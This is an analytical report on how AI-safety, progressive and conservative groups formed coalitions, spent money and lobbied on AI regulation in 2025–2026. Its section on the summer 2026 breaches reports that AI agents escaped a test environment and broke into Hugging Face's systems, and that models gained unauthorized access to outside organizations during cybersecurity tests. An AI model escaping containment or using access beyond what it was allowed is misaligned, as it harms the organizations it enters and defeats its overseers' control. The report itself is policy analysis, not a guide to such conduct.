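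Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who introduced the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. It spent about $8 million against him. Super PACs that favored AI safety rules, including groups tied to Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent $19 million for him. Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Neither AI camp had spent heavily to elect Lasher, but a super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

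NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Encode's Nathan Calvin disagreed in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), saying Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks began. In his view, the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin had an interest in showing that attacks on safety advocates backfire, and the $19 million spent in support of Bores probably also contributed to his rise. Rogelberg wrote that it is hard to say whether such spending decides any election. Observers had expected Lasher to win anyway.

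The AI industry didn't gain much in policy from the election result either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. On election night, he told both AI camps, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you."

Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores had warned the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. If Bores is right, the super PAC threatens future bills more than existing laws, since groups in California cannot sponsor a bill unless a legislator will introduce it. But the spending did not deter everyone. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia won his primary in Utah after attacking AI super PACs.

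Leading the Future united donors more clearly than it united organizations. By late June, super PACs on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million in the 2026 elections, about two-thirds of it on Bores. The press accounts of the race do not mention the unions, children's groups or consumer groups that had fought the moratorium. Many of these groups are charities, which cannot legally support candidates. Others may have seen little reason to choose between two Democrats who both favored regulation.

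Leading the Future also cannot explain the earlier alliances, because it was formed after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Kovacevich argued that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. If so, each side organized partly because it saw the other's political activity as a threat.

### The breaches of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that provides tools for sharing AI models. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Advocates had until then relied mostly on laboratory experiments and forecasts to warn about AI escaping human control, but they could now name companies whose systems AI agents had entered.

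Within ten days, on 30 July, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led a joint letter asking the Trump administration for an independent investigation, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot," the signers wrote. They included the Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Demand Progress Action, Public Citizen, and the technical AI safety research groups FAR.AI and Palisade Research.

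FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported that dozens of progressive groups, public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate the next day. The signers included Public Citizen, Indivisible, the Tech Oversight Project and Climate Defenders. They blamed OpenAI's choices about the test and objected that companies could run such experiments without legally enforceable safety standards.

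The breaches brought in some new partners. FAR.AI, Palisade Research and Climate Defenders had not signed the letters of 19 May or 30 June 2025 against the moratorium. The campaigns' subject changed even more than their signers did. In 2025, the safety groups had mostly adopted their partners' concerns about children, artists and fraud. After the breaches, progressive groups campaigned on containment and testing, which had mainly been safety groups' concerns.

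But the groups wrote two separate letters in two days. The news reports name only Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI as signers of both. Writing separately may have been practical, since a Republican administration was unlikely to respond to a letter led by Indivisible. The 20 organizations that wrote to the Senate in September came closer to a single alliance, after more incidents and more time to negotiate.

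Public officials also responded. In mid-September, ten House members, including three Republicans, asked party leaders to bring forward AI oversight bills, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. On 24 September, the attorneys general of 23 states demanded federal regulation, citing the Hugging Face breach, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). In November, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus. Its founders said the breaches had shown that Congress needed to understand the risks better, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026).

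In 2025, forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium, which would have stopped them from enforcing their own states' laws. Only 23 signed the 2026 letter about the danger from AI itself, which asked for new federal rules at a time when Trump was calling fears about AI a "hoax". This rough comparison suggests that, even after real breaches, it was harder to unite officials behind a demand for regulation than against a measure that took away their powers.

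Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Trahan cited the breaches when she called for hearings on the bill. Groups that wrote to Congress that summer could therefore point to the breaches as evidence of danger and try to improve a specific bill.

### Did the allies need to share beliefs?

Another view is that groups need compatible beliefs to cooperate, even when they face a common threat. Whittier, in *Rethinking Coalitions*, cites a comparison of many case studies in which most alliances grew out of similar beliefs. Threats could activate existing ties between groups but did not produce coalitions across deep ideological differences.

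Whittier's own example is the campaign against pornography in the 1980s. Feminists and conservatives both wanted to reduce or eliminate pornography, but they opposed each other's wider movements. They had limited contact and kept most of it partial or hidden. Whittier calls them collaborative adversaries, meaning opponents who pursue one shared goal without forming a coalition.

Haydu (2012), in *Frame Brokerage in the Pure Food Movement, 1879–1906*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about a campaign that ended in the federal Food and Drug Act. The groups involved did not have to agree on what was wrong with adulterated food, and Haydu found that their different reasons helped broaden the coalition. Farmers feared big businesses in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food created unhealthy appetites and led people to drink. The National Consumers' League argued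 that women should enter politics over food because they protected the household.

Opponents of the moratorium gave equally varied reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats quoted the Teamsters union and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, among others. The Teamsters called the moratorium a disaster for working people, while the Institute wanted to keep state bans on pornographic deepfakes. The National Fair Housing Alliance feared that consumers would become "raw materials" for training AI, and the National Conference of State Legislatures defended states' powers. The Democrats chose these quotations to show variety, so the selection makes the reasons look more evenly spread than they were, but the groups did have different reasons.

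Conservatives outside Washington had further reasons to oppose the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that it would undo a new law to protect children, and that her legislature would not meet again for two years. Steinhauser thought many evangelicals distrusted AI because they believed God had given humans a special place that nothing else should take. A secular biosecurity researcher could oppose the moratorium without sharing any of these reasons.

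The opponents did not need to agree on which state laws were good, because they asked Congress only to let the states decide. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights alliance, acknowledged in its letter that its signers were still debating many state AI bills.

Van Dyke and Amos reconcile the two sets of findings by pointing out that loose, temporary alliances need less agreement than ones whose members plan and meet for years. The moratorium fits this explanation well. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis resembled Whittier's collaborative adversaries because they worked for the same result as left-wing groups, but through their own audience and Republican contacts. The letter of 30 June went further, because the Institute for Family Studies and Demand Progress openly signed it together.

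### Groups that stayed out

Only two AI safety organizations, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, signed the first big letter against the moratorium. The Future of Life Institute signed the 30 June appeal, but the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed neither. Musicians' unions and environmental groups signed the first letter, although the moratorium had far less to do with their main work.

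PauseAI, ControlAI and the institute may have felt less threatened by the moratorium, since they want a halt or a ban that no single state could impose. That would reconcile their absence with the threat hypothesis, but it does not explain the absence of the Center for AI Safety. The Center's Action Fund had sponsored SB 1047 a year earlier, and the moratorium would have blocked any similar law for a decade. Its absence is easier to explain by the departure of people who had run the SB 1047 campaign, or by the organizers' choice of whom to invite.

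Differences between the organizations explain more here than the threat does. Van Dyke and Amos report that groups that work on several issues are more likely to join coalitions, and that joint work takes money and staff time. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode worked on present harms as well as future ones, and both had federal policy staff. PauseAI and ControlAI have a narrower aim, and a letter about rents and deepfakes would have done little to advance it.

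Danger from AI does not appear to have been enough on its own to produce cooperation. PauseAI and ControlAI, which are among the groups that fear it most, are missing from most of the joint appeals to lawmakers. Greater fear can make a modest alliance less attractive, because people who expect AI to cause human extinction may see little value in a disclosure law.

Groups can also oppose the same measure with different partners. In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation did not sign Demand Progress's letter against the Great American AI Act. Instead, it worked with the 203 state legislators who wrote to Congress that month, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Both letters opposed the same three-year freeze on state laws, so the threat alone cannot explain why the group joined one and not the other.

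## Did brokers bring the groups together?

Brokers, who link groups that lack ties to one another, might explain why a group signed one letter and not another against the same measure. A common threat does not explain that choice. If brokers produced the cooperation since 2023, groups should mostly have joined campaigns whose organizers they already knew, and groups outside those networks should have stayed away even when they faced the same threat.

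### Research on brokers

Van Dyke and Amos cite a study by Corrigall-Brown and Meyer (2010) of Win Without War, an American coalition against the Iraq War. Past collaborations and the social connections of five activists explained which organizations joined. This is better evidence than the presence of an energetic organizer, because it also accounts for the organizations that did not join.

Missing ties can also prevent an alliance. When day care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organizations never joined them. Ferree and Roth (1998) found that the feminists were busy with other issues and had nobody in their own ranks to argue for the strikers.

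Fred Rose's book *Coalitions Across the Class Divide* (2000) is about labor unions, peace groups and environmental groups. He found that loggers trusted their own experience of the forest while environmentalists trusted scientific studies, and that union members found peace activists' long discussions of process a waste of time. The most successful alliances between unions and peace groups had a leader, whom Rose called a bridge builder, who could speak to each side in its own terms. Rose surveyed 271 members of three organizations by telephone and drew on over 200 interviews about converting military industries to civilian work. In a review, Lyon-Callo complained that Rose rarely showed the data behind his claims and apparently interviewed no timber workers, although he wrote about them at length.

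Rose also acknowledged that workers are more open to alliances during a strike or lockout. The American Prospect's *Solidarity Sometimes* retells his example of paperworkers in Jay, Maine, who had long accepted polluted rivers and a high cancer rate to keep their jobs. After International Paper tried to break their union in 1987, they joined Greenpeace and Ralph Nader in getting the town to adopt its own environmental ordinance. Greenpeace had existed for years before that, so the alliance required the workers' dispute with the company as well as a willing partner.

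If brokers mattered in the AI campaigns, they should have known both sides before the groups acted together. It should also be possible to trace who invited whom, and the partners should be groups that probably wouldn't have met otherwise.

### Which organizations appear most often?

The table compares the sponsors of two California bills with the signers of three letters to Congress. The sponsor lists come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. One letter opposed the moratorium (30 June 2025), one opposed the Great American AI Act (June 2026), and one addressed federal safety rules (September 2026). The table includes every organization that appears at least three times and some that appear twice, counting affiliates as one organization.

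| Organization | SB 1047 sponsor | SB 53 sponsor | June 2025 letter | June 2026 letter | September 2026 letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Encode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Common Sense Media | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Demand Progress | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Design It For Us | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
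| Tech Oversight Project | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Alliance for Secure AI | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Institute for Family Studies | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Secure AI Project | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |

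Economic Security Project and Encode lead partly because they were two of only three sponsors on each bill. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us were registered supporters of SB 53, and would tie with Encode if support counted as much as sponsorship. Appearing often doesn't mean a group recruited the others. Economic Security Project helped shape the California bills, but it was one of more than 130 signers on two of the letters.

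The September 2026 letter allows a test more like the Win Without War study. Sixteen of its 20 signers appear in at least one of the four earlier documents. Two more, FAR.AI and Humans in Control, had signed a letter that July asking the Trump administration to investigate the OpenAI breach. Only CommonDefense.us and Public Knowledge appear in none of these five documents. In a review of coalition research, the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) likewise found that a coalition's members and leaders partly reflect past collaborations, and that later alliances repeat the pattern unless someone deliberately forms new relationships.

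But well over 100 organizations that signed in June 2025 did not sign in September 2026, so having worked together before was far from a guarantee that a group would sign again. Some groups would also have kept reappearing without a broker because AI policy is their main work.

### People who worked on more than one campaign

Nathan Calvin has the best-documented career of this kind. According to Encode, he ran the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's joint work with Wiener and Encode on SB 1047. He was still the fund's senior policy counsel on 19 August 2024, when he recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours. He then moved to Encode, where he became general counsel, and a speaker biography calls him "a central figure" behind SB 53.

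Calvin's contacts mattered more because Encode was tiny. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that it had three full-time employees that October. Calvin had also spent a year working for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Encode itself had some experience in Congress before the moratorium fight, and claims credit for a provision in the fiscal year 2025 defense act on human control of nuclear launches.

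Calvin seems to have kept an alliance going more than he created one, since the Action Fund and Encode had similar aims and were already partners when he changed jobs. He also carried his working relationship with Wiener's office from one bill to the next. The founders of the Secure AI Project, who had also worked at the Center for AI Safety, did much the same. This helps explain how the SB 53 campaign kept experienced organizers after the Action Fund stopped sponsoring.

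Teri Olle, of Economic Security Project's California affiliate, was politically further from the safety groups. She wanted the public to decide how AI would benefit society. Her organization, which she spoke for on both bills, brought the plan for a public computing cluster. But the published accounts do not seem to identify who introduced her to the safety groups. Even Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written from the supporters' side, does not name who arranged the deal to combine the two wish lists.

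Scott Wiener is the most likely broker. He had met AI researchers at gatherings in San Francisco in 2023 and, as the bill's author, could combine both groups' proposals in it. If he did arrange the deal, the most important broker in California was a legislator employed by neither side. Astral Codex Ten also guessed that Dan Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047, though that would have connected the campaign to one powerful person rather than to another organization.

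Brad Carson's case is less clear. His group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped organize the campaign against the moratorium. As a former congressman, Carson probably had useful contacts, but the evidence covers only what his organization did.

The July 2026 letter on the OpenAI breach is better evidence that Carson acted as a broker, because he and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led it and both safety groups and progressive groups signed. In May 2026, Steinhauser had signed a letter to President Trump with Steve Bannon, and in June his organization joined unions and progressive groups in opposing the Great American AI Act. He therefore had ties to both camps, although signing each camp's letters does not by itself bring them together.

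### Who reached the conservatives?

In 2025, the most influential conservatives seem to have acted on their own. Mike Davis did not need a safety group to introduce him to Bannon, whom he called on 30 June. Bannon told Nguyen that he already disliked the moratorium and large technology companies, although he had not planned to spend that morning on them. Two weeks earlier, Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) had described Bannon's warnings about AI. Joe Allen, an AI critic, worked on Bannon's show, *War Room*, and Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book *Dark Aeon*, according to Woolf.

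Republican officials also had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium. Texas state senator Angela Paxton published an open letter asking the Senate to remove the moratorium, which threatened her state's new child protection law. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Woolf that Senator Josh Hawley was one of the first lawmakers to say "we've gotta burn this proposal to the ground". MacKenzie had an interest in crediting his own group with persuading Hawley, so his account of Hawley's early opposition is fairly credible.

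Safety groups probably did more to bring in state legislators and the Institute for Family Studies. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped with the letter from 260 legislators, half of them Republicans. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, also signed the 30 June letter by name, alongside more than 130 organizations. The institute signed the two letters in the table that Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed, but not the one that Demand Progress organized without them. This suggests that the safety groups connected the institute to the alliance. But two letters are weak evidence, and the institute may have left the June 2026 letter unsigned because it disliked the text or the mostly progressive signers.

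By 2026, safety organizations were seeking out conservatives. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reported that Humans First, a conservative group opposed to AI, began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety. Amy Kremer, a former leader of the conservative Tea Party protest movement, became its chair, and Joe Allen became an organizer. According to Spitfire News, Humans First held nine town halls in one month, starting in Florida, and Allen promoted the tour on *War Room*.

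Humans First then led the letter to Trump that Steinhauser signed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) counted more than 60 signers from Trump's movement. They wanted an executive order requiring safety tests before companies release frontier models, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Besides Bannon and Kremer, the signers included Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's lobbyist, and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. The letter connects a safety organization to a conservative group it had started, and that group to activists with a large Republican audience.

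The Future of Life Institute also tried to introduce people who would not have met otherwise. In January 2026, it brought about 90 political and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). The organizers kept the guest list secret, so church leaders and progressive organizers didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. Intelligibberish is an obscure website, so its account may be unreliable. Van Dyke and Amos describe the World Social Forum as a similar meeting place, where left-wing groups from many countries form alliances.

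A declaration of AI policy priorities appeared within a few months. Its supporters included Bannon, Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Senator Bernie Sanders, labor unions and a conservative think tank. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that the new allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

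The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacked Humans First as a fake grassroots movement and claimed that safety groups had recruited Allen to gain access to the right. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers. The Center for AI Safety has had ties to it. The Dossier is openly hostile, but The New York Times also traced Humans First to the Center. The charge that the group's support is fake is weaker, because Kremer told The New York Times that the "monster of social media" and the lack of regulation had drawn her to the cause, and Bannon had been warning about AI since at least mid-2025. Safety organizations gave people who were already concerned about AI a new organization to work through.

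### Would the groups have cooperated anyway?

Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, thinks that many of its partners would not have found one another without active coordination. Qureshi's introduction to their interview describes Encode as "spearheading an unlikely coalition" of conservatives, grieving mothers, actors and safety researchers. The coalition was that varied, but we can't tell from its variety how many of these partners Encode recruited. Every joint letter needs someone to write it and collect the names, so every successful campaign has an organizer, who may get credit for an alliance that would have formed anyway.

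Joint action can also create ties between groups. After the moratorium fight, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that public anxiety about AI was "creating solidarities that maybe didn't exist before", according to the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*. If groups met because Congress threatened them all at once, both brokers and that threat contributed to their later cooperation.

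The June 2026 letter is the clearest case in which existing ties failed to unite the groups. Demand Progress organized it, and Economic Security Project and Common Sense Media signed. All three had previously worked with two safety groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and all faced the same proposed freeze on state laws. Neither safety group signed, probably because they wanted to improve the draft and the letter asked Congress to reject it.

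The same letter also shows that much of the alliance did not depend on any single broker, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. About 40 of the signers on Check My Ads' list had also signed the letter that those two groups helped lead a year earlier. They include ParentsTogether Action, the Society of Composers & Lyricists, and Shared Hope International, which campaigns against sex trafficking. Encode may have helped introduce some of them to AI policy in 2025, but by 2026 Demand Progress and Common Sense Media could evidently reach them too.

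Brokers made more difference to small, demanding alliances than to letters with many signatories. Demand Progress could replace a missing signatory with another from its contacts, but SB 53's three sponsors had to negotiate together for months. All three already had staff or partners from the SB 1047 campaign. With so few people involved, an organizer's departure or a lost friendship could have done serious damage.

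*Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* examined the split between two antiwar coalitions, United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER, in the 2000s. The split weakened the ties between the former partners. The quarrel over the Great American AI Act did not have that effect on the AI groups, which had no joint organization to break up and had only chosen different ways of opposing the same freeze. Three months later, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress Action and Economic Security Project Action joined the Institute for Family Studies in signing the letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published.

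## Did a shared funder base bring the groups together?

The organizers of these campaigns needed salaries, and several of their employers have taken money from the same two donors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Some critics conclude that the donors direct the movement. Shared funding could produce cooperation in that way, but also in others:

- Funders could require groups to work together as a condition of a grant.
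- Funders could choose groups that already agree and would probably cooperate anyway.
- Funders could pay for staff and meetings, which makes joint work affordable.
- Funders could give so much that groups no longer need to compete for donations.

Groups that share a donor may have worked together because of the funding or because they already agreed, and a list of shared donors is not enough to tell which. Suppose one foundation supports two groups that later sign the same letter demanding audits of AI companies. Its money may have made no difference if it chose them because both already wanted audits, but if it paid the person who drafted the letter and collected the signatures, there might have been no letter without it. The terms and timing of the grants help to distinguish these cases, as does the behavior of funded groups that did not sign.

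### Research on money and coalitions

Van Dyke and Amos summarize a meta-analysis by McCammon and Van Dyke (2010), which found that plentiful resources together with compatible beliefs were often essential to a coalition. Compatible beliefs were sometimes enough by themselves, which suggests that money mostly helps groups that already want similar things.

Groups that are short of money may want to pool what they have, but a group struggling to survive has little time or money to spare for joint work. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that coalitions are more likely when resources are plentiful. In Wisconsin, for example, unions supplied support staff and a means of communication to a network of labor and environmental groups. The network lasted ten years and collapsed partly because that support declined.

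Money can also change what a group asks for, even when no funder explicitly orders the change. The Ogoni people of Nigeria mainly wanted autonomy and indigenous rights, but they emphasized pollution and economic exploitation to win the support of organizations such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International. *Mobilization at the Margins* (Cress and Snow, 1996) studied 15 organizations of homeless people in eight American cities and found that benefactors influenced both their survival and their tactics. AI safety groups are much richer and often have several donors, so they should find it easier to refuse any one of them.

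### Who pays for the safety groups?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants, far above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. The recommendations included $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which had already been awarded a larger advance of $520,000.

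All three grants were for general support, so the groups could spend the money as they chose. The published terms do not require them to work with anyone else. Encode had so few employees that half a million dollars could have covered much of its payroll.

Two of SB 53's three sponsors therefore shared a donor, Tallinn. But the Action Fund was recommended more money than either of them, and it sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53. This suggests that Tallinn's grants did not determine which groups worked together.

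Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, support AI safety partly through Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support* (2022) records a grant of $5,160,000 to the Center in November 2022. A second grant followed in April 2023. That October, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to cover about one more year. The Center had the first two grants when it published the extinction statement in May 2023, but Open Philanthropy had decided to end its support before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047.

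The Future of Life Institute receives and gives grants. Tuna and Moskovitz donated $1 million to it about a decade ago, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The institute has supported Encode, though the amount is unclear.

### How the grants are chosen

Tallinn chooses the groups with help from evaluators. In 2025, twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. An evaluator might value a group's first $200,000 highly, because it would keep the group open, and the next $200,000 much less. Tallinn made similar estimates of how far to rely on each evaluator. Software used both sets of estimates to simulate how to divide the money, and Tallinn could adjust the result.

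The evaluators included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. So people who worry about extinction helped choose which groups to fund, and they would naturally favor groups that shared their worry. This supports the idea that funders select groups that already agree.

However, the evaluators who advised the donors did not all favor the same groups, and they do not seem to have shared a single plan for the movement. The main panel of six, which included Bourgon and Soares, accounted for only $12,000 of Encode's grant. A panel of three that included Mowshowitz accounted for the other $504,000, and for nearly all of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute itself.

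The fund also tries to bring in other donors by making some of its grants matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if others give too. He pledged $719,000 to FAR.AI this way. To collect the full amount, FAR.AI would have to raise $719,000 elsewhere if he matched gifts dollar for dollar, or about $240,000 if he paid three dollars for each dollar given. The fund says the pledges are meant to make groups more independent.

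The Survival and Flourishing Fund also tells other donors where more money would be useful. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how the evaluators' estimates would divide another $15 million. The Action Fund would get $840,000, the Secure AI Project $220,000 and Encode $170,000. Donors who follow this advice will support the same groups as Tallinn without coordinating with him. Such lists also rank the groups against one another, so the groups still compete for money even after a generous round.

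### Which signers had these donors?

Twenty organizations signed the letter of 16 September 2026 that asked the Senate for binding safety standards. At least seven have received money from Tallinn or Moskovitz. The table compares these seven with six other recipients that did not sign as organizations. It uses the 2025 announcement, the 2026 grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed, and the early donation that Forbes India reported. The amounts include matching pledges.

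| Organization | Public grants | Signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 (2025) | Yes |
| Encode | $516,000 (2025) | Yes |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 (2025), $875,000 (2026) | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | $1 million (about 2015) | Yes |
| Humans in Control | $23,000 (2026) | Yes |
| Institute for Family Studies | $295,000 (2026) | Yes |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 (2025) | Yes |
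| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 (2025), $1,305,000 (2026) | No, but Daniel Kokotajlo signed as an individual |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 (2025) | No |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 (2025), $1,039,000 (2026) | No |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 (2025) | No, but Malo Bourgon signed as an individual |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 (2025), $1,842,000 (2026) | No |
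| PauseAI's international organization | $1,497,000 (2026) | No |

Tallinn supported six of the seven signers through the fund. Moskovitz supported two, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety would bring his total to three if the Center and its Action Fund counted as one organization.

The shared donors mainly connect the safety groups. They funded six of the eight safety organizations that signed the letter, but only one of the other 12 signers, the Institute for Family Studies. Other foundations may connect some of the consumer and technology groups. One candidate, not covered in this comparison, is Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

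Groups with these donors did not always sign. PauseAI did not, although it was recommended more money in 2026 than any of the seven signers received in a single year. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $1,610,178 to SeedAI, which also did not sign. FAR.AI and Palisade Research both do technical research, had grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz in 2026, and signed the July letter about OpenAI's breach, but only FAR.AI signed in September.

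The Institute for Family Studies seems to have become an ally before it received Tallinn's money. It signed the letter against the moratorium in June 2025 but does not appear among that year's recommendations. Its grant is on the 2026 list, which gives no exact dates, so the money may even have come after the Senate letter. This order of events is more consistent with a funder choosing a group that already agreed than with a funder paying for agreement.

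### Why seven is a minimum

Donors to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups can remain anonymous. If someone who openly supports Encode also gave $1 million privately to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), neither the donor nor the group would have to disclose the gift. The two groups would still appear to have no donor in common. The Action Fund is also a 501(c)(4), and its grant appears in the table because Tallinn's fund chose to publish it.

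More than seven signers could therefore have these donors. The gap matters most for Americans for Responsible Innovation, because it published the September letter and helped organize several earlier ones.

### The claim that one network directs the movement

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, makes one of the strongest versions of the accusation, alleging "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It reports that Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize "Pacing the Frontier", and it names Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute as financial supporters of Encode. One of Guidelight's leaders had worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from a fund created by Sam Bankman-Fried, the jailed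 cryptocurrency executive. The newspaper found similar ties among the researchers who investigated OpenAI's breach.

It also examined the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in September 2026 with a warning about AI. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. Nathan Calvin of Encode reposted the announcement within 15 minutes.

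Malone and Malone make the charge more broadly in *The Machine That Decides What You Know*. They describe "a surprisingly small and interconnected world of billionaires, foundations, nonprofits" and companies behind the campaign for regulation. They argue that effective altruists paid to build the field of AI safety, helped define the threat and are now helping to define the solutions.

The shared donors and careers are real, and Coxon had clearly planned his publicity, but he did not need a donor's instructions to arrange an interview before resigning. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft that became the FRONTIER Act almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach, though the Stanford Review includes the bill's introduction, two days after the disclosure, in its sequence of suspicious events. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were paid by AI companies and did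 not depend on grants to safety groups.

Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made a more specific accusation, which Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described but did not verify. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Bass claimed that alarming stories about AI raise the value of this investment, and that the investment helps fund both METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and a center that supports journalism about AI.

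Moskovitz replied that the shares were in his foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Coefficient Giving's head, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organization. Forbes India reported that the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel suspicions of a conflict of interest. The transfer answers the charge of personal enrichment, but their philanthropy will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. According to Protos, the stake could be up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic, worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation.

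Tallinn led the investment round in which Moskovitz bought his stake. Sayer Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, used this connection to question ControlAI's motives, since Tallinn was its only publicly named funder. ControlAI wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence and advised on an American one. Ji first claimed that it drafted both, but later corrected this.

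The grants are evidence against the idea that the donors are protecting Anthropic. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, and PauseAI wants to stop Anthropic and its rivals from developing frontier models. Investors who mainly wanted to raise the value of their shares would be unlikely to fund either campaign.

Opponents of AI regulation have also concealed who was paying for their publicity. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes influencers being offered deals such as $5,000 per video to warn about Chinese AI. The money came from Build American AI, a sister organization of Leading the Future. The group had also paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future said a vendor had used that platform without its knowledge. Obsolete does not link The Stanford Review or Bass to any of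 this money.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk to try to find out who was funding its critics. In early August 2025 it served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Encode had filed a brief in the dispute supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

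Other non-profits also received subpoenas. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that a man brought legal papers to Tyler Johnston's home on 19 August. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. According to The Decoder, OpenAI demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

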